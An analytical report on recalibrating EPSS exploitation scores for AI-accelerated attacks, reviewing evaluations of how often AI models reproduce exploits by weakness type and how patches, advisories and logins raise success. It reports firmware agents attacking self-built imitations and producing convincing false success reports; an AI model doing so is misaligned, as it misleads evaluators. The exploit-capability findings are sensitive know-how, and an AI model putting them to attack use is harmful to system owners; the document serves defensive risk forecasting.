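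The team has to run this test on current scores and repeat it after every new version, because applying a correction estimated for version 4 to version 5 may count the same attacks twice. The test doesn't require working out how much of the increase AI caused.

### When defenders act on the scores

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If thousands of organizations quickly patch the flaws with the highest scores, attackers find fewer vulnerable machines and may move on. Suppose 100 flaws each have a correct score of 0.40, so about 40 should be exploited, but fast patching leads attackers to give up on 15 of those. Only 25 are then exploited, which makes the observed-to-expected ratio 0.63 and the scores look too high. If defenders respond by lowering the scores and patching more slowly, the attacks may return.

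This effect may be growing while AI improves. According to CSO Online, more than 120 security vendors have built EPSS into their products, and Anthropic recommended it to defenders the same week it announced Mythos Preview. A fall in exploitation of high-scoring flaws after April 2026 could therefore come partly from faster patching. Attackers might also shift toward low-scoring flaws because they expect defenders to leave those unpatched. Jacobs and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but knew of no evidence for it.

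The effect of patching on the count depends on what counts as exploitation. EPSS counts attempts even against machines that don't have the flaw, so patching reduces the count only if attackers notice and stop trying. Many don't, as shown by the thousands of old flaws still under attack. Patching should have more effect on catalogs that rely on reports of actual break-ins, because an attempt on a patched machine usually causes no incident to report.

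The problem is worst inside a single organization. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* advises security teams to compare what they prioritized with what attackers exploited, and use the result to improve their model. But if a team patches every flaw that scores above 0.10, attackers can succeed only with lower-scoring flaws or high-scoring ones the team hasn't patched yet. High scores will then look like false alarms and low scores like misses, even if every score was right. To avoid this, the team needs to record when it patched each flaw and count attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Deliberately vulnerable decoys, such as VulnCheck's canaries, also help because they stay unpatched, although they can't record attacks if attackers have already lost interest in the flaw.

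## Choosing the form of the update: uniform, uneven or earlier

A team that finds its scores too low still needs a rule for turning each old score into a new one. "AI triples the risk" could mean tripling the probability of attack, the odds, or the rate at which attacks arrive, and these give very different results for a CVE that scores 0.6. The team also has to decide whether to apply the same factor to every CVE, and whether AI causes more exploitation or only earlier exploitation.

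### Three ways to triple a risk

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p ÷ (1 − p). A score of 0.05 means odds of 0.053, or 1 to 19, and a score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5.

The hazard is the rate at which exploitation arrives per unit of time. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, convert EPSS scores into hazards with a standard formula:

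daily hazard = −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

A score of 0.05 gives a hazard of 0.0017 per day, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.031. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added up and scaled to longer periods. Shaffer and Voicu point out that scaling a 30-day score of 0.9 linearly to a year would give a probability above 1.

The table applies a factor of 3 in each of the three ways. For any other factor k, k replaces the 3 in the formulas.

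| Score p | Probability × 3: 3p | Odds × 3: 3p ÷ (1 − p + 3p) | Hazard × 3: 1 − (1 − p)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 (impossible) | 0.818 | 0.936 |

For low scores, the choice hardly matters. Epidemiologists rely on the same fact when they treat a ratio of hazards as a ratio of probabilities, and *Population attributable fraction* gives the exact relation between the two. By its formula, tripling the hazard multiplies a probability of 1% by 2.97 but a probability of 60% by only 1.56.

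A small share of CVEs have high scores, but they account for much of the exploitation. In the December 2022 test of EPSS version 3, about two-thirds of the CVEs that attackers exploited had scored at least 0.36. Attackers exploited nearly four-fifths of the CVEs with scores that high, so the probability of exploitation for that group could not have tripled. Even if AI had tripled the odds for every CVE on the list, the number exploited would have risen by at most about 73%. When an update raises the odds or hazard by some factor, the number of exploited CVEs therefore grows by a smaller factor.

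Multiplying every CVE's probability by the same factor is right if AI changes a single step that every exploitation must pass. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw only if they want to and can write a working exploit, and they can write one 30% of the time. If AI raises that to 90%, every CVE's probability triples. In this case, no CVE's probability could have been above 30% before the increase.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this form. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. A ratio calculated for one attack scenario may not hold for another with a higher starting probability. Gidwani and Russell (2020) give a medical example in *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence*. In an analysis of smoking cessation, researchers multiplied smokers'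 survival probabilities by ratios from another study and got survival probabilities above 1 for some groups of former smokers.

Multiplying every score by 3 and capping the result at 1 gives a forecast of certain exploitation for every CVE that scored above a third, which erases the differences between them.

Scaling the hazard is right if AI multiplies the rate of attack by the same factor throughout the month. If that factor is three, attackers do three months' work in one, so the new 30-day probability is what the 90-day probability would have been at the old rate. The formula 1 − (1 − p)³ also holds when the hazard varies from day to day, as long as AI triples each day's hazard.

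Shaffer and Voicu face the same choice when they estimate how much an organization's defenses reduce risk. Suppose a firewall blocks 70% of attacks on a flaw with a 0.6 chance of exploitation. If there is only one attack that month, the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If attackers make many independent attempts, it falls only to 1 − 0.4^0.3, or 0.24. Shaffer and Voicu use the first formula because it is simpler, but acknowledge that it can understate the remaining risk.

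Scaling the hazard is usually the better default for AI, because AI raises the rate of attempts by letting existing attackers work faster and letting more people attack.

### When only the base rate has moved

Multiplying the odds is exactly right when exploitation has become more or less common but the signals still separate exploited CVEs from the rest as well as before. Statisticians call this prior shift or label shift.

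By Bayes' rule, a CVE's odds of exploitation are the odds for an average CVE multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its signals. If the likelihood ratios stay the same and the base rate moves from b to b′, every CVE's odds change by the same factor:

k = [b′ ÷ (1 − b′)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the equivalent formula for probabilities, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derives it for any number of outcomes. If the base rate doubled from 2.5% to 5%, k would be 2.05, so a score of 0.05 would become 0.098 and a score of 0.6 would become 0.755. Tripling the odds corresponds to a rise in the base rate from 2.5% to about 7.1%.

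The correction is especially simple in logistic regression, a model that adds up points for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) examines events such as wars, which occurred in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries. To save effort, researchers can collect data on every war but only a small sample of the peaceful pairs, which makes war look far too common. The paper shows that correcting for this changes only the constant that the model adds to every total. Tripling the odds means adding ln 3, or about 1.1, to that constant. The first EPSS model also added up points, so a uniform odds uplift would have required changing only one number in its spreadsheet. Later versions don't work this way, but anyone can still apply the odds formula to their published scores.

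Both Elkan and Saerens et al. state the condition that the mix of characteristics must not change within either the exploited or the unexploited group. For EPSS, this means that attackers exploit more flaws but choose the same kinds of products and weaknesses as before, and that the same share of the flaws they exploit has public exploit code. This could be roughly true if AI worked like extra staff for existing criminal groups. It would be false if AI helped mainly with certain types of flaws, or if it led attackers to exploit flaws they used to ignore.

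It was also false in the previous section's invented example, in which AI made exploit code common for flaws that nobody attacks. The base rate didn't change, so the formula gives k = 1 and leaves the predicted total at about twice what it should be.

The formula needs the same care when the base rate falls. The share of CVEs exploited within 31 days fell this year from 0.82% to 0.56%, so applying the formula mechanically would multiply all odds by 0.68. That would be right if the extra CVEs of 2026 had the same mix of characteristics as the flaws attackers had always ignored, and if nothing else had changed.

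Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate the new base rate without data on outcomes. Their method uses the old base rate as its first estimate. It then adjusts every score to the current estimate, averages the adjusted scores to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average. Adjusting the network's outputs to the estimated share raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they were adjusted to the true share.

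This method would be dangerous here because it attributes any change in the signals to a change in the base rate, though it is tempting for anyone who has EPSS scores but no sensor data. In the exploit-code example, the share of CVEs with exploit code rose from about 6% to 21%. If exploit code were the only signal, the method would estimate that the base rate had jumped from 2.5% to 35%, although attackers had exploited the same number of CVEs as before. The method also needs well-calibrated scores, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that modern classifiers are often overconfident.

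### What a uniform uplift changes in practice

Multiplying every CVE's probability, odds or hazard by the same factor preserves the ranking, because all three rise with the score. The one exception is that probabilities capped at 1 after multiplication become tied.

Suppose a team can fix only 20 CVEs a month and picks those with the highest scores. A uniform uplift doesn't change which 20 it fixes, however large the factor and even if the uplift is accurate.

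A team with a fixed threshold gets a longer queue instead. If it patches every CVE that scores at least 0.10, tripling the hazard means it will patch every CVE that used to score at least 0.035. That cutoff would be 0.036 if the odds tripled and 0.033 if the probabilities tripled, so the choice of form hardly matters here. In the first section's example of 100 vulnerabilities, the queue would grow from five to 20, because the 15 that scored 0.08 would join the five that scored 0.40.

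The longer queue is the right response if the risk has tripled. Elkan shows that the best threshold for acting depends only on how bad each of two mistakes is, here patching a flaw that nobody attacks and leaving one that somebody does. If AI changes the probabilities but not how bad those mistakes are, the threshold should stay the same. But if the uplift is wrong, the team does extra work on CVEs that are no more dangerous than before.

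The ranking can change if a team also weighs the damage an attack would cause. Suppose one flaw scores 0.6 and would cost $1 million if exploited, while another scores 0.05 and would cost $10 million. The expected losses are $600,000 and $500,000, so the first flaw ranks higher. If the hazard triples, the expected losses rise to about $940,000 and $1.43 million. The order reverses because the first flaw was already likely to be attacked, so its probability had less room to grow.

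### Different multipliers for different vulnerabilities

An uneven update gives each CVE a multiplier that depends on its characteristics:

pᵢ′ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the CVE's current score, xᵢ is a set of characteristics such as the type of weakness or whether a patch is public, and m(xᵢ) is the factor by which AI changes the hazard of CVEs with those characteristics. A multiplier of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and a multiplier below 1 lowers it. The uniform update is the special case in which m is the same for every CVE.

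The new scores should also add up to the number of CVEs that attackers exploited, within the range that chance allows. This constraint stops a team from raising the scores of every group that seems worrying. The count has to use the same definition of exploitation as the scores, so CISA's catalog can't supply the count for EPSS scores.

Many updates can satisfy the constraint. In the 100-vulnerability example, the scores predicted 4.0 exploited vulnerabilities, but attackers exploited six. Each update in the table raises the predicted total to about 6.0.

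| Old score | Vulnerabilities | Probability × 1.5 | Odds × 1.72 | Hazard × 1.62 | Hazard × 3.5 for the lowest group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.035 |

The three uniform updates are similar, and all fit case A, where the excess was spread over every group. Only the last column fits case B, where nearly all the excess came from the lowest group. In this example, choosing between a uniform and an uneven update matters much more than choosing between probabilities, odds and hazards.

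The total isn't enough to make that decision. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studied the same problem in banking, where lenders often have an estimate of how many borrowers will default but don't yet know which ones. He used eight methods to raise the average default probability in a set of scores from 1% to a target of 5%. Seven matched or nearly matched the target, but they implied different abilities to tell defaulters from other borrowers. The implied chance that a random defaulter scores higher than a random non-defaulter ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the original scores.

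The eighth method, the base-rate formula, gave an average of 6% instead of 5% because Tasche had deliberately changed the mix of borrowers in a way the formula doesn't allow for. The same can happen with CVEs, so a team that uses a uniform multiplier should find the value that makes the forecasts add up to the right total instead of calculating it from the old and new base rates.

Choosing between uneven updates requires more information. One source is a count of exploited CVEs for each group, which allows a separate estimate for each. Another is outside evidence on how the groups compare. Gidwani and Russell describe a study of whooping cough in Brazil that used such evidence. The researchers knew the overall death rate for infants of each age and the shares who had received no dose of vaccine, one dose, or two or three doses, but not the death rate for each of these groups. Another study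 had found that one dose cut the risk of death to 32% of the unvaccinated level and that two or three doses cut it to 5% of that level. The researchers could then calculate each group's death rate from these ratios, the shares and the overall rate.

The same calculation works for CVEs. Suppose 1,000 CVEs each score 0.02, so the scores predict 20 exploited CVEs, but attackers exploit 27. Other evidence suggests that AI has raised the risk twice as much for 200 of them, perhaps flaws with easily analyzed patches, as for the other 800. At such low scores, multiplying the hazard is almost the same as multiplying the probability, so the multiplier m for the 800 has to satisfy

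0.02 × (800 × m + 200 × 2m) = 27

This gives m = 1.125 for the 800 and 2.25 for the 200, or new scores of about 0.023 and 0.045. A uniform update would have given all 1,000 a score of 0.027. The new scores are only as accurate as the assumed ratio of two, and estimating such ratios from attack data is a separate problem.

An uneven uplift, unlike a uniform one, can change which flaws a team fixes first. If one CVE scores 0.08 with a multiplier of 1, and another scores 0.03 with a multiplier of 4, the second rises to 0.115 and overtakes the first.

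### More exploitation or earlier exploitation

AI could lead attackers to exploit more flaws overall, or to exploit the same flaws sooner. Both changes raise the 30-day exploitation probability for a newly published CVE, but they have opposite effects on the probability for older CVEs.

Suppose attackers will eventually exploit a CVE with probability L, and that the delay between publication and the first attack follows an exponential distribution with a median of M days. Then the share of eventual exploitation that is still to come halves every M days, and after t days it is 2^(−t/M). The chance that the first attack comes within 30 days of publication is

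L × (1 − 2^(−30/M))

VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, although much of that fall may only reflect the growing number of new CVEs. The lower median raises the formula's result from 0.159 × L to 0.229 × L, a 44% increase with no change in L.

For a CVE that is 180 days old, the chance that the first attack comes in the next 30 days is

L × (2^(−180/M) − 2^(−210/M))

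This is 0.0563 × L with a median of 120 days and 0.0481 × L with a median of 80, a fall of about 14%. Attackers reach the flaw earlier, so less of the exploitation is left for later. In practice, a team also knows whether anyone has attacked the CVE yet. If nobody has, the fall is smaller by less than one percentage point for L up to 5%. The two effects cancel out at an age of about 126 days, so younger CVEs become riskier and older ones less risky.

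| | New CVE, next 30 days | 180-day-old CVE, next 30 days | Ever exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| More: L rises by 44% | +44% | +44% | +44% |
| Earlier: median delay falls from 120 to 80 days | +44% | −14% | No change |

A team that looks only at the first month after publication can't tell whether exploitation has increased uniformly or only become earlier. If it has only become earlier but the team raises all its scores by 44%, its scores for six-month-old CVEs will be about 68% too high.

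The 14% fall applies only to CVEs published after attackers became faster. A six-month-old CVE from before the change has not yet been through a period of faster attacks. If attackers now move faster on old flaws too, its 30-day risk also rises by 44%, at least for a while. If AI helps them only with fresh patches, the old CVE's risk doesn't change.

A sudden increase in speed would therefore cause a temporary surge in exploitation. If CVEs appear at a steady rate and the median delay drops from 120 to 80 days for all of them at once, the number of newly exploited CVEs would be 44% higher than normal in the first month. The surge would shrink to about 10% after six months and 2% after a year, as attackers run out of old flaws they would have exploited later anyway. If AI increases L instead, the number would rise and stay up. CISA added about twice as many flaws to its catalog from August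 to late November 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but four months of data aren't enough to tell which of the two is happening.

These results depend heavily on the exponential distribution, which fits real delays poorly. With a median of 120 days, it puts 16% of first attacks in the first 30 days after publication and none on or before publication day. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 29% of its 2025 cases by publication day.

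Shaffer and Voicu use the Weibull distribution, which allows the risk to fall with age. They fitted it to the time between publication and listing for 1,362 CVEs in CISA's catalog, leaving out those that CISA listed on or before the day of publication. The estimated shape parameter was 0.605, which means that the risk fell steeply with age (a value of 1 would mean a constant risk). CISA often lists a flaw well after the first attack, so the researchers suspect that the true decline is even steeper. If delays follow this distribution, a fall in the median from 120 to 80 days raises the 30-day risk of a new CVE by 23%, instead of the 44% expected under a constant risk, and lowers that of a six-month-old CVE by only about 1%.

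There is little direct evidence on whether AI has led attackers to exploit flaws sooner. Mosk could not estimate the delay for the firms with early access to Mythos Preview because attackers had exploited too few of their flaws after disclosure. But acceleration is a good reason to let the multiplier depend on a CVE's age. For example, a team could raise the scores of CVEs in their first month and not change the scores of those older than four months until it has evidence about them.

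### Models with a single AI factor

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) represents AI's effect on security with one number, an "AI amplification factor". The paper treats the open vulnerabilities in a system as a queue. New vulnerabilities join it, and each one leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. The factor multiplies the rates of arrival, exploitation and patching.

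The table shows the results for a factor of 4, with all figures per unit of time. In the last row, the defenders don't use AI, so the factor doesn't change their patching rate. The last column is the share of arriving vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, calculated from the other two columns.

| | New vulnerabilities | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Factor of 4 for attackers and defenders | 20 | 8.24 | 41% |
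| Factor of 4 for attackers only | 20 | 13.23 | 66% |

When attackers and defenders both use AI, everything in this example happens four times as fast. The number of exploited vulnerabilities quadruples, but the chance that attackers exploit any particular one before it is patched stays at 41%. The number grows exactly in proportion to the speed-up, although the paper's introduction describes growth under equal scaling as potentially faster than proportional. When only attackers use AI, the number of exploited vulnerabilities grows by a factor of 6.4, while the chance that any particular one is exploited before it is patched grows by a factor of 1.6.

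The same AI factor of 4 can therefore leave the risk per vulnerability unchanged or raise it by 60%, depending on what defenders do. Neither result justifies multiplying EPSS scores by 4. The model also describes exploitation within one system, while EPSS forecasts attacks anywhere on the internet. Yun and colleagues chose the factor of 4 as an illustration. They tested the queue model on more than 4,000 open-source bugs, but the test covered only discovery and patching. They also treat all vulnerabilities as equal and leave differences between types to future work.

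Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses separate factors for more discovery and faster exploitation. One factor, k, multiplies the rate at which people find vulnerabilities, and the simulations try values from 1 to 10. Another, m, divides the time attackers need to develop a reliable exploit. A flaw is exposed from the moment an exploit exists until defenders fix it:

exposure = repair time − (exploit development time ÷ m), or zero if this is negative

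Even the same value of m hurts organizations that patch slowly more than those that patch quickly. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to develop an exploit and now need 10. A flaw that takes 30 days to fix is now exposed for 20 days instead of 10, while a flaw that takes eight days to fix isn't exposed in either case. However, an organization's patching speed doesn't directly affect a CVE's EPSS score.

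Faghani calls k "a first-order control parameter rather than a claim of uniform AI impact". He expects AI's effect to vary with the programming language, the architecture and maturity of the code, how well developers have tested it, and the class of vulnerability. He suggests extending the model by replacing k with a factor that differs between systems and changes over time. His simulations use invented networks of 260 systems, so they can show how such factors interact, but not how large they are.

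## Reading capability evaluations by type of vulnerability

Updating forecasts by different amounts for different flaws requires evidence that AI helps attackers more with some flaws than with others. Capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do, are the most direct source. Their headline results are averages over whichever flaws the testers chose, and the underlying success rates range from zero to almost 90%, depending on the type of weakness, the software, and what the testers gave the model to work with.

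### What a test supplies and what counts as success

A model that receives the patch for a flaw and a running copy of the vulnerable software has much less to do than one that receives only a CVE number. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) gave models the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a virtual machine running the unpatched version. CVE-GENIE, the system in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian et al., 2025), starts from a CVE's public record and has to install the affected open-source project itself. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) supplied the source code and CVE description for 80 web flaws. *ReproBench* (He, Wu et al., 2026) supplied only the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras.

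| Study | Models | Supplied | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Source code, CVE description | Triggering the flaw in the running application |
| Ullah and colleagues | o3, o4-mini (spring 2025) | CVE record, source code, any patch or advisory | An exploit that passes an automatically written check |
| *FORGE* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (autumn 2025) | CVE information, the vulnerable package | Triggering the flaw in a small application built for the test |
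| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex models (late 2025) | Patch, source code, working virtual machine | Crashing the kernel |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2 and two others (first half of 2026) | CVE number | Triggering the flaw in the real firmware |

None of these tests has a defender who notices the attack. The model also knows which version it is attacking, or can choose it, while an attacker on the internet often has to guess the version and configuration. In testing, a failed attempt on a kernel flaw cost Pu and colleagues about $6 on average, but on a real network it could also crash the target or set off an alarm.

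Some test conditions make the models look weaker than they would be in practice. CVE-GENIE stopped after $5 or 45 minutes on each CVE, and 198 of its 841 attempts failed because they reached one of those limits. Liu and colleagues didn't let their agents use a web browser. A determined attacker can spend more, use a browser, and step in when the model gets stuck.

### Headline results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on exercises where a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The model also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.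 The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would normally trigger alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Its notes on AISI's results suggest that the newer version was the one the partners had, so the April figures probably understate how capable the partners' model was. This may also explain why AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos, as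 reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses ExploitBench, a test covering 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and earns credit for up to 16 capabilities per flaw. These range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, or running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the scores measure capability and don't account for refusals by the public versions.

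In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure exploit writing. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovering flaws much less clear, partly because no discovery test was still hard enough to separate the best models. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Exploit writing matters more than discovery for correcting EPSS scores, because EPSS only scores flaws that have already been found.

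### From a crash to a usable exploit

A model can do fairly well on ExploitBench without producing any exploit that gives an attacker full control. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

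Pu and colleagues counted any kernel crash as success, although they checked by hand that the main model's crashes came from the right flaw. The virtual machine ran a tool that detects memory errors as soon as they occur, which makes them easier to demonstrate. Security researchers had already shown that all 100 flaws are exploitable, but the study doesn't show how often a model could get from a crash to an exploit.

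*FORGE* recorded how far each attack got. Of the 603 CVEs, 179 never got a working test application. The other 424 ended as follows.

| Furthest point reached | CVEs | Share of all 603 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of exploitation | 15 | 2% |
| Flaw triggered | 81 | 13% |
| Significant effect, such as reading protected data | 295 | 49% |
| Full compromise | 33 | 5% |

The success rate is therefore 68% if triggering the flaw is enough and 5% if the attacker needs full control. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rules, which never count some types of flaw as full compromise because those types don't normally allow it. ExploitGym has the same problem. It tests models on 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and counts only code execution as success. Its developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution, even with standard protections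 switched off, so a model can fail because the flaw can't be exploited that way.

What an attacker gains by triggering a flaw also depends on the type of flaw. If the attacker wants to take a service offline, a crash is enough. Triggering a web flaw often exposes data immediately. With a memory flaw, a crash is usually only the first step, and modern systems have several protections against the remaining steps. A 60% success rate on memory flaws is therefore weaker evidence about real attacks than a 60% rate on web flaws.

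### Unevenness by weakness type

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the better of the two models that Pu and colleagues tested, reproduced 56 of the 100 kernel flaws in a single run, averaging $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. Rerunning the failures raised the total to 64, and further attempts added nothing. The model did worst on race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap with the right timing. In the first run, it reproduced 7 of the 24 race conditions (29%), compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws (64%).

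The model also did better on spatial memory errors, which involve reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, than on temporal ones, which involve using memory after the program has released it. Excluding race conditions, it reproduced 13 of 15 spatial errors (87%) and 36 of 60 temporal errors (60%). CVE-GENIE used older models on different software and also reproduced a larger share of spatial errors (8 of 13 heap overflows) than temporal ones (3 of 10 use-after-free flaws). These counts are small, but the agreement between two such different studies makes the pattern more believable. The part of the kernel that contained the flaw made no clear difference.

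CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) in up to three runs, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Liu and colleagues' best combination of agent and model reproduced 18 of 80 flaws in at least one of three attempts. The next table compares the two studies' results for common web weaknesses. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Weakness | What it lets an attacker do | Ullah and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
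|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser send unwanted requests | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| SQL injection | Insert commands into a database query | 11 of 21 (52%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in other users' browsers | 65 of 142 (46%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 16 of 37 (43%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
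| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests for the attacker | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

Of the five vulnerability types, cross-site request forgery was the easiest for AI models to exploit in both studies, and server-side request forgery was fairly hard in both. But SQL injection was the hardest in the web study and the second easiest in the other. Both studies used models from spring 2025, so the models' age doesn't explain the difference. A team that read only the web study might wrongly conclude that AI hardly changes the risk from SQL injection.

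### How much of the difficulty is in the installation

The agents did badly on SQL injection in the web study mainly because they couldn't get the applications running. These applications need a database and several connected services, and the agents set up only about one of the 12. In a separate experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, Liu and colleagues gave the best agent a valid login token, and it triggered 67% of the flaws. The agents did much better on prototype pollution, a flaw in JavaScript libraries that lets an attacker change properties shared by many objects. They reproduced five of eight such flaws, which are easier to set up because installing a library usually takes little more than one command.

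The type of software made a similar difference for CVE-GENIE. It reproduced 73% of the CVEs in libraries and frameworks, 45% in web applications, 41% in embedded and networking software and 18% in desktop applications. *FORGE* uses small test applications, which avoid much of the installation work. It triggered 63% of the CVEs on which CVE-GENIE had failed (182 of 287), not far below the 72% it triggered among those CVE-GENIE had reproduced. *FORGE*'s newer model may have helped, but the result suggests that many of CVE-GENIE's failures had little to do with how hard the flaw was to exploit. *FORGE* also failed mostly when building the application, at rates from 5% for C# to 74% for Rust.

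Firmware is the extreme case because an agent that starts from a CVE number has to find the right firmware file, unpack it, and run it on a computer with a different kind of processor. He et al. ran each of five models three times on each of 30 firmware flaws: ten buffer overflows (a spatial memory error), ten command injections and ten authentication bypasses. The agent triggered the flaw in the real firmware in only 8 of the 150 combinations of flaw and model (5.3%). At least one model succeeded on three of the buffer overflows, one of the command injections and one of the authentication bypasses.

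In 45% of the runs, the agents built an imitation of the device and attacked that instead. These runs often produced working attack code and a convincing report, so a careless grader could have counted them as successes. This was especially likely with command injection, because an agent can demonstrate the idea with a short script without using the firmware.

GLM-5.2 accounted for five of the eight successes and GPT-5.5 for only one, although GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high on ExploitBench. According to He and colleagues, GLM-5.2 did better because it was more persistent in looking for firmware and had better fallback plans. A single score for "hacking ability" would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this task.

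A forecast of real attacks should give much less weight to difficulty installing the software than to difficulty with the flaw itself. The victim has already installed the software, and an attacker who wants a copy to practise on can buy the router or ask a person to set up the server. The 2025 agents did badly on database-backed web applications like OpenEMR, yet attackers began exploiting OpenEMR within a day. The low success rates for firmware and complex services therefore do little to justify a low multiplier for those groups. The low rate for race conditions is better evidence for a low multiplier, because it remained low even when the agents had a working copy of the kernel.

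### What information is worth

Patches and their accompanying messages help models a great deal. When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' messages from the patches, the better model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. With the messages included, it reproduced 6 of the 8 flaws whose messages explained how to trigger them, but only 6 of the 13 whose messages didn't mention a triggerable problem. The researchers also examined 13 flaws that the models never reproduced. In 8 of them, the model had misunderstood the cause. In one case, the patch and its message pointed to the wrong object in memory.

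Ullah and colleagues took 15 CVEs that their system could reproduce reliably and withheld parts of the record. The system still reproduced 11 without the security advisory, including any demonstration in it, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the short CVE description. These were easy cases, so withholding the same information would probably reduce success more on typical CVEs.

A published demonstration helped CVE-GENIE write exploits for some types of weakness but not others. For flaws that expose sensitive information, it succeeded on 75% of CVEs with a demonstration and 22% of those without. For cross-site scripting, the rate was 46% either way. Across the 25 most common weakness types, the rates were 56% with a demonstration and 43% without, though CVEs with several weaknesses may be counted more than once. If a model from early 2025 could write an exploit for more than 40% of the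 CVEs that had no public demonstration, the absence of public code is less reassuring than it used to be, at least for open-source software.

An agent's success also depends on whether it has access to an account. In the experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, the best agent's success rate fell from 67% with a login token to 50% when it had to log in itself, and to 8% when it received no login information. AI should therefore help attackers more with flaws that need no login than with flaws that do, other things being equal.

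Evaluation results also depend on the software around the model, which is easy to overlook. CVE-GENIE divides the work among several agents that check one another. When Ullah and colleagues gave the whole job to a single agent running o3, with the same tools, it reproduced none of the 15 easy CVEs. An evaluation therefore measures a model together with its tools, instructions and budget, and better tools can raise the success rate without a new model.

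### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Average performance has risen so fast that a failure from 2025 is weak evidence about today's models. Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's other network simulation, of an industrial control system, in April 2026, but a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later. AISI had rightly warned against reading much into the first failure, because the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers. By August, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the 32-step corporate attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of a set of end-to-end attack scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

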